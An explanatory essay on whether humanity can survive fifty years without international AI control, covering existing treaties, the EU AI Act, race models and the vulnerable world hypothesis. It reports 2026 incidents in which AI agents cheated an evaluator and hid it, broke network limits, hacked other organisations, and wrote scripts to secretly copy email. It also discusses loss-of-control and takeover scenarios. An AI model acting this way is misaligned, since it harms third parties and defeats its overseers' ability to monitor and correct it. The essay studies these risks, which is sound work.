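# Can humanity survive the next fifty years without international control of AI, and what would such control have to cover?

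## What the question means and what rules exist now

International control of artificial intelligence (AI) means that states agree limits on how anyone may build or use AI, and set up some way of checking that all of them keep to the limits. The idea entered politics in earnest in 2023. That spring three founders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, proposed an agency for superintelligence on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, soon supported the idea, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024). Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. (Since September 2026 the US government has also used the word for AI in general; the treaty proposals mean the narrower thing.)

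No such agency exists. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, warned that advanced AI could pose an existential risk and asked the countries that host its development to agree on red lines. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that warns of extinction from AI, published the most detailed draft of a strong agreement in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft's fifteen articles would bind the United States and China first, and forbid them to develop superintelligence or to let anyone in their jurisdiction do so.

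### Three versions of the claim

People who want an international agreement to control AI often say that humanity will not survive without one. This can mean at least three things. Survival may be impossible without an international regime, it may be possible but much less likely, or a regime may simply help. A regime is a set of rules, institutions and checking procedures that several states accept for one area of activity.

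The claim that humanity cannot possibly survive the next fifty years without international control of AI is very hard to defend, since one believable path to survival without a treaty would refute it. A slightly softer "necessity claim" is worth testing: humanity will not, or very probably will not, survive the next fifty years unless an international AI regime exists.

Some invented figures show how much the necessity claim can differ from the other two. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving without a regime and a 97% chance with one. The necessity claim is then false, but the regime would remove more than two-thirds of the danger, which few policies could match. If the chances are instead 5% and 8%, the necessity claim is true, but the regime is close to useless. So a person can reject the claim and still strongly want a treaty, or accept it and have little hope that a treaty would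 help.

The comparison can also overstate the effect of a treaty, because governments that manage to agree on AI are probably more cautious than governments that do not, and some of their better odds would come from that caution. The comparison should instead estimate how much a regime would change the odds for governments as they are.

People often use arguments for one version of the claim to support another. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) builds a legal case for regulation on the premise that the risk of extinction from AI is not zero. That may be enough to justify some regulation, but it is nowhere near enough to show that humanity dies without it. MIRI makes a much stronger claim, that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. But this supports the claim that an international agreement is necessary only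 if we also assume that somebody will build such AI without one.

### What counts as survival

The next fifty years run from December 2026 to December 2076. Humanity would fail to survive them if it went extinct. People who study these risks usually also count a permanent loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future as a failure to survive, even if billions of people are still alive. The term "existential catastrophe" covers both. A permanent worldwide dictatorship that held power through AI would qualify, and some critics fear that a strong enough system of international control could turn into one.

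Survival here includes a collapse from which people recover, even if a war or an engineered pandemic kills most of the people now living. This definition makes it harder to show that international control is necessary for survival, because a world without a treaty could go very badly and still avoid existential catastrophe.

Researchers differ on which outcomes count as catastrophic. Druzin and colleagues sort the possible outcomes by whether humans control a very powerful AI and whether it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals in conflict with what its developers or users intend. They class an AI that nobody can control but that behaves well as "not catastrophic", although they grant that people would in many ways lose their agency to it. If that loss were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe under the definition above. Two experts who expect the same future may therefore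 give different odds of survival.

### How a frontier model is made and run

What an international regime can control depends on how companies build AI. To build a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, a developer needs thousands of AI chips in one or more data centres. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, as MIRI points out. Many proposals start with chips because they are physical, expensive and come from few places.

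The next step is training, the computation that produces the model. The model starts as a very long list of more or less random numbers. The developer feeds it a stretch of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts each number slightly to reduce it, then repeats this through trillions of words. In further training, the developer rewards the model for good answers and finished tasks. This stage in particular can go wrong, because a model may learn to collect the reward without doing what the developer wanted.

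The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it performs. MIRI cites an estimate that by 2025 about 30 models had taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the first being GPT-4. Nvidia's H100 chip performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best and perhaps 40% of that in practice, so 10,000 of them would take about a month to perform 10²⁵. Those chips would cost about $300 million at the 2025 price MIRI gives, around $500,000 for sixteen. A law can set a compute threshold, above which a developer must report a training run, ask permission for it or not do it at all.

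Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same capability with less computation. This algorithmic progress lets more capable models stay under a fixed threshold. A regime can lower the threshold over time or try to restrict the research itself, which is much harder to see from outside than a data centre.

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. They fit in files that anyone with access can copy, and whoever has a copy can run and alter the model. Some developers publish their weights, and they cannot recall these open-weight models once people have downloaded them. Controlling weights therefore requires security against theft and rules about publication, and both have to work before the files get out.

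Running the trained model is called inference. Each answer takes far less computation than training did, but a company may use a great deal in total if it has many users or lets a model work on a problem for hours. An agent is a model that a developer has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and allowed to choose its own next steps towards a goal. Rules at this stage would cover what agents may access, who monitors them and who can stop them.

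AI agents can be hard to keep in bounds. Between May and July 2026, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. No human directed the individual steps. A UN panel of scientists examined the case in a September 2026 brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. This was a small loss of control, in which people temporarily could not reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The activity stopped, but the panel notes that this does not show that humans will keep control of more capable agents.

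### A scale of regimes, and what stands on it

Proposals differ widely in what they would require of states. The table lists the kinds of regime from weakest to strongest, with a precedent from another field for each.

| Kind of regime | What states accept | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | A channel for warning one another of accidents and attacks | The Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963 |
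| Shared scientific assessment | A common account of the evidence, with no duty to act on it | The UN's climate science panel |
| Common testing standards | The same safety tests everywhere, with results that others can trust | International civil aviation standards |
| Licensing with inspection | Permission before the dangerous activity, and outside inspectors | IAEA inspections |
| Prohibition | A ban on a whole kind of technology | The Biological Weapons Convention |

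The order reflects how much freedom a state gives up, which is only a rough guide to how much safety it gets. A ban that nobody can check may protect people less than a testing standard that everyone follows. States can also choose more than one row. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment expected several overlapping institutions to emerge rather than a single agency, and so far that forecast looks right.

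The US-China dialogue on AI belongs near the bottom, with the hotlines. Shared assessment is further along. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus in August 2025, and in February 2026 it appointed 40 members, whom the UN had picked from more than 2,600 applicants. But the vote to appoint them was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China and Russia in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

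The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports every year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI outside the military. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, it "will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy". The panel's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as strictly scientific, which includes documenting disagreement as well as consensus. Its audience is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN member states that first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, as Johnson reports in *From AI to 'killer robots'*. The Dialogue has no power to regulate either. Still, the panel's brief on the OpenAI incident makes a fair argument for this kind of body: AI failures cross borders, and no single company or country sees enough of them to recognise every pattern.

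Binding rules exist mainly in Europe. The EU AI Act applies in all 27 member states, and its bans on certain practices took effect in February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. The Next Web lists among the banned practices social scoring, the untargeted scraping of facial images, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and police use of live facial recognition and similar systems in public. Bans are the strongest kind of rule, but these restrict only what people do with AI, not what an AI system may be capable of.

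The Act's provisions on general-purpose models are more relevant to survival. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Article 55 then requires the developer to test the model, assess and reduce such risks, and report serious incidents. These requirements are legally binding, but they cover only the European market, so they have little effect on a company that trains a model elsewhere and never offers it in Europe.

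The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU and with more members, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024 but is not in force. It can take effect only after five signatories, including at least three of the organisation's member states, have ratified it and a further three months have passed. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but not China. Only the EU had ratified the treaty, in May 2026, so it could not take effect before February 2027.

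Ratифication alone would not make the treaty a safety regime. Its text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect their national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use. The OpenAI agents broke out during training and evaluation, the stage that the research exclusion tends to cover. Parties must consider whether some uses of AI call for a moratorium or ban, but each decides for itself. They report on their own progress, appoint their own overseers, settle disputes by negotiation and may leave on about three months' notice.

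That leaves licensing with inspection, which no agreement between states provides for. The White House Accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments between AI companies and one government, so it falls outside the scale.

### Whether international law already requires action

Druzin and colleagues argue that the gap is unlawful, because states already have a duty under the precautionary principle to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. The principle's best-known wording, in the 1992 Rio Declaration, is that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. The principle has since spread to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and to trade rules on food safety. Druzin and colleagues reason that if it now protects human health in general, it must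 cover a threat to every human life, and that the alarm among AI experts is serious enough to trigger it.

The second half of the argument rests on the right to life. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that states must guard against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including some that are not imminent. In a case against Australia, it considered sea-level rise ten to fifteen years ahead. Human rights law places no direct duty on companies, but it obliges a state to regulate what companies do on its territory. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* argues that the two halves together require governments to regulate AI developers now, without waiting for proof of the danger.

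Critics answer that the benefits of AI are certain and the extinction risk is speculative, so precaution would sacrifice a great deal for very little. The jurist Cass Sunstein objects more generally that strong precaution forbids "regulation, inaction, and every step in between", because each has its own dangers. The reply is that the principle requires the cheapest effective measure, not a full cost-benefit analysis, and that Sunstein himself accepts a large margin of safety where a catastrophe is possible but nobody can estimate its probability. This reply is decent, but it assumes that people know which measures are effective, and the article proposes none.

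A more recent ruling, the International Court of Justice's July 2025 opinion on climate change, partly supports the argument. The court treated precaution as a guide to the care that states must take to prevent significant environmental harm. Foster explains in *Stringent due diligence under customary international law* that such duties belong to customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. A customary duty on AI would therefore bind the United States and China even if neither signed a treaty.

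But the court was speaking of the environment, and lawyers dispute whether the principle applies more widely. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* notes that in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that no international court had yet authoritatively recognised precaution as a principle of general or customary law. It also cites a scholar who limits the principle to the environment. Many authorities read the principle as permitting regulation, not requiring it. That weaker reading seems the safer one for AI, and it would still help a government defend its restrictions against a complaint under trade law.

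The larger weakness is enforcement. No court or treaty body holds states to a duty to prevent extinction by AI, and even the International Court of Justice's climate opinion is not binding, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons notes in *The ICJ's Climate Change Advisory Opinion* (2025). Even if a court recognized such a duty, a treaty might not follow. In the climate opinion, the court held that states must make good-faith efforts at collective action but "are not required to conclude treaties".

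## The argument that survival requires international control

The argument for the necessity claim has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People can build AI that is able to end humanity or permanently disempower it.
2. Somebody may build it before anyone knows how to make it safe.
3. The harm would cross borders.
4. No single state or company can prevent the harm alone.
5. Humanity therefore needs joint control of AI to survive.

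The word "may" makes the second line too weak to support the necessity claim, which is that humanity very probably will not survive without joint control. If somebody may build such AI too early, it follows only that humanity may not survive without that control. The argument needs the stronger premise that somebody will very probably build unsafe AI of this kind within fifty years. There is good evidence for the weaker wording, but the stronger wording depends on judgements about which experts disagree.

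### Which dangers could kill everyone

AI could cause a catastrophe if people misuse it, if it sets off a war between states, or if humans lose control of it. Any of these could kill many people, though killing everyone is much harder.

Biological attack is the most serious form of misuse. The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026) describes the fear that criminals could use AI to create and spread a disease that kills most of the world's population. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in September 2026 that it had blocked attempts to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons. AI has also helped scientists design new viruses, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). So a pandemic made with the help of AI is a realistic danger. But a disease could kill everyone only if it reached remote islands,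 ships at sea and communities that had shut themselves off, and if nobody was immune to it.

Cyberattacks are even less likely to kill everyone. In 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI to attack about 30 companies and government agencies. A far larger attack could cut off electricity, water and food to whole countries, and millions might die of hunger and disease. People who depend little on computers would have a good chance of surviving.

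The risk of nuclear war is harder to dismiss because the weapons already exist. Nuclear deterrence works when each side can still retaliate after a surprise attack. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), noted that AI, drones and better remote sensing threaten this ability, especially for states with small arsenals. A government that expects to lose its missiles in a first strike has a reason to fire them early. A large nuclear war could kill billions, though probably not everyone.

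Even MIRI, which thinks superintelligence would most likely kill us all, does not expect extinction from misuse or war. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which sets out MIRI's draft agreement, says humanity "can probably survive" these dangers. It says the same of extreme concentrations of power, which rulers could build with AI surveillance, propaganda and policing. People would live through that, but if it were permanent it would still be an existential catastrophe. The argument for international control could therefore rest on either a lasting dictatorship or loss of control over AI, and its supporters nearly always mean loss of control.

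Survivors of a war or a pandemic could recover, but people might not get that chance after losing control of a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that an AI capable of disempowering humanity might kill people on purpose, for example to stop them building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that take no account of human survival. It could also detect and defeat attempts to rebuild. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports that the computer scientist Stuart Russell asked AI developers in November 2026, "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?"

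Nobody has built such a system yet. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that could enable a loss of control, according to The Korea Times. It came out in February, before the summer's incidents, and called the risk unusually ambiguous. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned of a disaster far short of extinction, saying that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six months to a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

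Over fifty years, where AI is heading matters more than what it can do today. Many AI companies say they want to build AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI will automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Even if those forecasts are twenty years too early, such AI would arrive with more than twenty of the fifty years left.

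People may give a very intelligent AI system the means to defeat humanity, even if, as a sceptic can reasonably object, intelligence does not come with factories or weapons. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that people increasingly delegate decisions to AI, including whom to kill in a war, and hand over more power as AI automates more of the economy.

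### Whether anyone can make it safe in time

Nobody can read a model's weights well enough to explain why it made a particular choice. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can edit the weights by hand to give a model a chosen goal, or predict with certainty how it will act in situations unlike its training. According to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), the UN panel of scientists agreed in its July 2026 report that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, and that cases of agents violating instructions were accumulating.

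The best-documented case is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The Los Angeles Times reports that 700 agents were involved. The Hindustan Times reports that they compromised Hugging Face's production systems between 11 and 13 July 2026, and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own systems on 19 July. Russell says the agents also took control of a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure.

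In the press release for the UN panel's brief on the incident, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio named three conditions that researchers had long expected to lead to loss of control. An AI system must have a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it to do so. All three were present in this case. The agents pursued a goal that nobody had given them, which was to cheat on their cybersecurity test, and they had the skills to do it. OpenAI's defences failed at several levels, from network isolation to monitoring.

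The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws two lessons. The immediate one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, which is embarrassing but fixable. The more worrying one is that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done, which better security would not fix.

Making models more capable may not fix it either. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief's explanation that ordinary systems fail because they lack knowledge or make random mistakes, and that such failures become rarer as the systems improve. A misaligned agent's actions, by contrast, work together towards the wrong goal, so better planning can make its behaviour worse.

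The panel does not predict a severe loss of control or give a probability or date for one, but it refuses to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. That seems the right way to interpret a single incident, especially one that people managed to stop.

Some observers think the alarm has gone too far. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but obscures the real issues. OpenAI described the break-in as a by-product of models trying to solve their tests, an explanation that doesn't require the agents to have wanted power. This is only partly reassuring, because a goal as ordinary as doing well on a test was enough to produce a large, concealed attack on another company.

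Similar cases have followed. Days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported that three of its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing. On 18 November OpenAI reported that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though the agent never ran them. OpenAI suspects, but is not sure, that safety training meant to help models resist malicious instructions caused this.

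These incidents make it plausible that somebody will build superintelligence before anyone can make it safe, but they do not show that this is very likely, because safety methods could improve a great deal in the years or decades still available. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to solve the problem. Their main reasons are that companies still fail at easier tasks, such as stopping users from tricking a model into giving forbidden answers, and that a failure with a superintelligent system might leave no chance to try again. The claim that survival requires international control depends on this judgement more than on anything else, but they say they do not fully defend it in the paper.

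### Why stopping alone buys little time

The argument rests on the premise that the harm would cross borders. Human extinction would do so by definition, and a country could not escape it by banning AI at home. Smaller failures can spread too. Russell expects that incidents like the one at Hugging Face could easily happen in financial markets. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, where each country's safety depends on what the others do.

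A single country could still protect everyone if it were the only one able to build the dangerous technology. The United States comes closest to this position. Scher and colleagues estimate that if it paused on its own, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but could not enforce the pause elsewhere, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years to catch up.

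More recent figures suggest that the lead is short. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who works on language models, measures how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones by finding when a closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a fixed set of benchmarks. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. The closed model Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. Most leading open-weight models were two to six months behind at release.

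Other estimates are a little longer. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind in 2026, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate of 4.4 months from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer has described the report as partly advocacy, but the estimate is close to the others.

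These figures cover only models that companies have released. American companies also have unreleased models, so their true lead may be longer. Many people who download the largest open-weight models cannot run them. Kimi K3, an earlier version of the Chinese model, takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs a cluster of expensive chips. Most individuals cannot run it, but governments and large companies can.

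Stopping the leading companies could also delay superintelligence by more than the length of their lead. Suppose that American companies are two years away from superintelligence and Chinese companies are six months behind them. If the Americans stop and the Chinese keep up the same pace, superintelligence arrives in two and a half years. If the Chinese advance at half that pace because they have nobody ahead to learn from, it arrives in five years. That could be enough time for useful safety research, but it would only postpone the danger unless the research succeeded or the Chinese companies stopped as well.

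### Why developers cut corners in a race

Developers may know all this and still keep going. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) presents a simple mathematical model of the problem.

In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, differences in capability decide the race, and a team gains little by taking fewer precautions.

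Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 does not care who wins, and one with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The team would have won anyway in 1/*n* of cases, and in those cases its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. Teams keep cutting until the gain equals the cost, which happens at

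*s* = µ/(*en*), so that the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

This holds when µ is smaller than *en*. Otherwise every team chooses complete safety.

With µ = 1 and maximum enmity, the risk is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. If enmity falls by half, the risk drops to zero for two teams and 60% for five. The paper has further formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, they give these results:

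| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity always raises the risk, and more teams usually do. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With the importance of skill at µ = 5 and enmity at *e* = 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams but only about 1.3% for five. Only weak teams take chances then, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

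A more surprising finding is that teams are safest when they don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to take more risks. Inspectors under an international agreement might reveal how far each side has got, and if the agreement then broke down, the race could be more dangerous than before. Inspectors would do better to confirm that each side is keeping to the limits without revealing much else.

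Nobody can measure µ or *e* for real companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also assumes that a team can make its AI completely safe if it is willing to go slowly enough. MIRI would reject that assumption, so the model is too optimistic in that respect. It may also be too pessimistic, because it leaves out regulators, customers and courts, which can all punish a careless developer. The model still explains how teams that all want to avoid a disaster can make one likely. Besides formal agreements, Armstrong and colleagues suggest remedies including joint projects, shared technology and building trust between rivals.

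### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a more general version of the argument. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some have been grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. Nuclear weapons were grey because a bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to produce. If people could have made one from glass, metal and a battery, many cities would probably have been destroyed.

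According to the hypothesis, if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". This condition is roughly the world as it is now, and Bostrom defines it by three features:

- States cannot watch people closely enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to do something highly illegal.
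- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue their own interests, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50% in world economic output lasting over a decade. That would be worse than both world wars and the 1918 flu combined, but far short of extinction. Bostrom mentions a version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe but chooses a lower threshold. So the hypothesis could be true even if the necessity claim is false. For example, a future technology could kill two billion people and the rest could recover.

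Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability and places a race to build superintelligence under Type 2a. The other AI examples in the table follow from his definitions.

| Type | How devastation happens | Bostrom's example | An example with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes easy enough for a small group | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | AI that helps a small group to create a pandemic |
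| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to do something devastating | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | A race to launch superintelligence before it is safe |
| 2b | Very many actors each do a little damage | Much worse global warming | Companies and governments handing over control bit by bit |
| 0 | Everyone proceeds in good faith and is wrong | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | A superintelligence that passes every test and is still misaligned |

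In a Type 2a race, the leading developer has to choose between launching an AI that may not be safe and losing its lead to somebody more reckless. Bostrom draws a parallel with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere until calculations ruled it out. If the calculations had left a 1% chance, and ten more years of study would have settled the matter, the scientists might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first.

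International control is the natural remedy here, because the powerful actors are mostly states and no state can police the others. It would do much less against Type 0, because governments that all wrongly believed a superintelligence was safe could cooperate perfectly and still approve it. A regime that licenses dangerous AI is therefore only as reliable as its safety tests, which is one reason MIRI wants a ban.

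If Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is true and superintelligence is a Type 2a black ball, then the world needs some form of effective global governance almost by definition. Showing that the hypothesis is true is harder, and Bostrom does not try to. He calls it an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

In the Overcoming Bias post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson disagrees with the general direction of the argument. He has not seen a data series showing that it is getting easier for small groups to do enormous damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything else, though many people in technology say that it is. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone living 2,000 years ago, and the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared the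 deadliness of weapons and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

This is a useful check on Type 1 fears, but it is little help in judging a race between large companies and powerful states. The absence of a trend is also weak evidence against a sudden break. Michael Nielsen (2023) recalls in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that the American admiral William Leahy, who had long experience of weapons, insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off, and nothing in the history of ordinary explosives would have proved him wrong.

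Hanson's other objection, which is harder to answer, applies the lawyers' saying that extreme cases make bad law to policy about the distant future. He argues on Overcoming Bias that it is as easy to imagine an unlikely disaster caused by stronger global governance as one prevented by it. Bostrom says almost nothing in his paper about the drawbacks of stronger governance because he thinks people already know them well. Hanson replies that new technology could also create new drawbacks, and that somebody should look for them. An argument for international control should account for the disasters it might cause as well as those it might prevent.

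Nielsen accepts much more of Bostrom's argument. He proposes a rough opposite of the Vulnerable World Hypothesis, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which says that humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make its own end nearly inevitable, even if the world stays semi-anarchic. A range of possibilities lies between the two, and the claim that survival requires international control is true only near the vulnerable end.

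Nielsen also doubts that physics alone determines how vulnerable a world is. Whether a germ can cause a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems, and he thinks other dangers also depend partly on the defences against them. If so, people can make the world less vulnerable by improving their defences, as well as by controlling the technology. Nielsen believed in something like the friendly world for most of his life, but he now takes the other possibility seriously enough to doubt that open, aggressive scientific research should continue forever.

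The astronomer Michael Garrett argued in 2024 that AI could be the "Great Filter", an obstacle that nearly all civilisations fail to pass and that would explain why we see no sign of alien civilisations. He suggested that civilisations typically last less than 200 years once they have advanced technology, because they build superintelligence before they settle other planets. On this view, humanity needs to regulate AI quickly.

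This version of the argument is weak because its only evidence is that we have not found other civilisations, which has many other possible explanations. Life may rarely begin, or humans may be among the first to develop technology. In a 1978 passage that Nielsen quotes, Carl Sagan considered the idea that civilisations destroy themselves and called such despair "quite premature". AI also fits poorly as the filter, because an AI that had destroyed its makers would still exist and might spread through the galaxy just as visibly as they would have.

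### From shared danger to joint control

Even if no state can prevent the harm alone, an agreement between states may not be the only way to prevent it. Bostrom says that, under his hypothesis, one superpower dominant enough to impose safety on everyone else would be enough. Better defences might also work, as might a method of making AI safe that every developer had reason to use. The argument is complete only if its supporters can show that all such alternatives would very probably fail.

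Joint control might not need many states at first. The United States and China host most frontier development, and Scher and colleagues think a coalition led by the two could persuade or pressure nearly all other states to join, with sanctions if necessary. A regime between two rivals is hard to achieve, but much easier than a world government.

Bostrom thinks it is risky to wait for clear proof that superintelligence is dangerous before building a control regime, because states often take decades to negotiate an agreement and disaster could come soon after the proof. The disaster could even be the first clear proof. During the Cold War, both superpowers knew that they might destroy each other, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

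But the Cold War also counts against the necessity claim. Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons since 1945 without anything close to full international control. Treaties and other efforts against proliferation helped, and only nine states have the weapons today. Researchers disagree about how much luck this took. A 2013 estimate based on a record of near misses put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would avoid nuclear war below 50%. The political scientists Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller thought the danger had always been very low. If they were right, rival states can live with a terrible technology for a long time with only partial agreements. The comparison works better for war and misuse than for superintelligence, though, because nuclear weapons have no goals of their own and cannot copy themselves to another country.

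## The odds of surviving fifty years

People who think the world was lucky to survive the Cold War believe a typical year was more dangerous than people who think the world was fairly safe do. Even a small difference in yearly risk becomes a large difference in the odds of surviving fifty years, because humanity has to survive every one of those years.

### How a yearly risk adds up

Suppose the chance of an existential catastrophe is *h* every year. The chance of surviving one year is then 1 − *h*, and the chance of surviving fifty is (1 − *h*)⁵⁰. This is about 95% if *h* is 0.1%, 61% if it is 1% and 36% if it is 2%. Experience is a poor guide to which figure is right, because ten years without a catastrophe are 99% likely if *h* is 0.1% and still 82% likely if it is 2%.

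The danger from AI may be concentrated around the time somebody first builds AI that humans could not overpower. People might not get another chance if that AI is unsafe, but a safe one could help them prevent later disasters. Suppose this transition happens within ten years and carries a 10% risk, and that the risk afterwards is 0.1% a year for forty years. The chance of survival would be 0.9 × 0.999⁴⁰, or about 86%, and most of the danger would fall in the first decade.

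Whether the risk is constant or comes mostly from one transition makes a big difference to how long a regime has to last. Suppose a regime halves whatever risk there is while it is in force. The chances of surviving fifty years are then:

| | Constant risk of 1% a year | One transition with a 10% risk, then 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| No regime | 61% | 86% |
| Regime for the first ten years | 64% | 91% |
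| Regime for all fifty years | 78% | 93% |

A ten-year regime brings less than a fifth of the benefit of a fifty-year one if the risk is constant, and nearly three-quarters if there is a single transition. But a short pause helps only if people use it to make the transition safer.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by a group of forecasters, the US and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and spend the time on safety research. The writer Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) why it does not aim for a fifty-year delay. The agreement would probably collapse before then, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years. Chips hidden from inspectors would become more dangerous with time, and better chips and algorithms might eventually let almost anyone train dangerous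 AI. Each year of delay would also carry a risk of nuclear war and pandemics, which safe AI might help to prevent.

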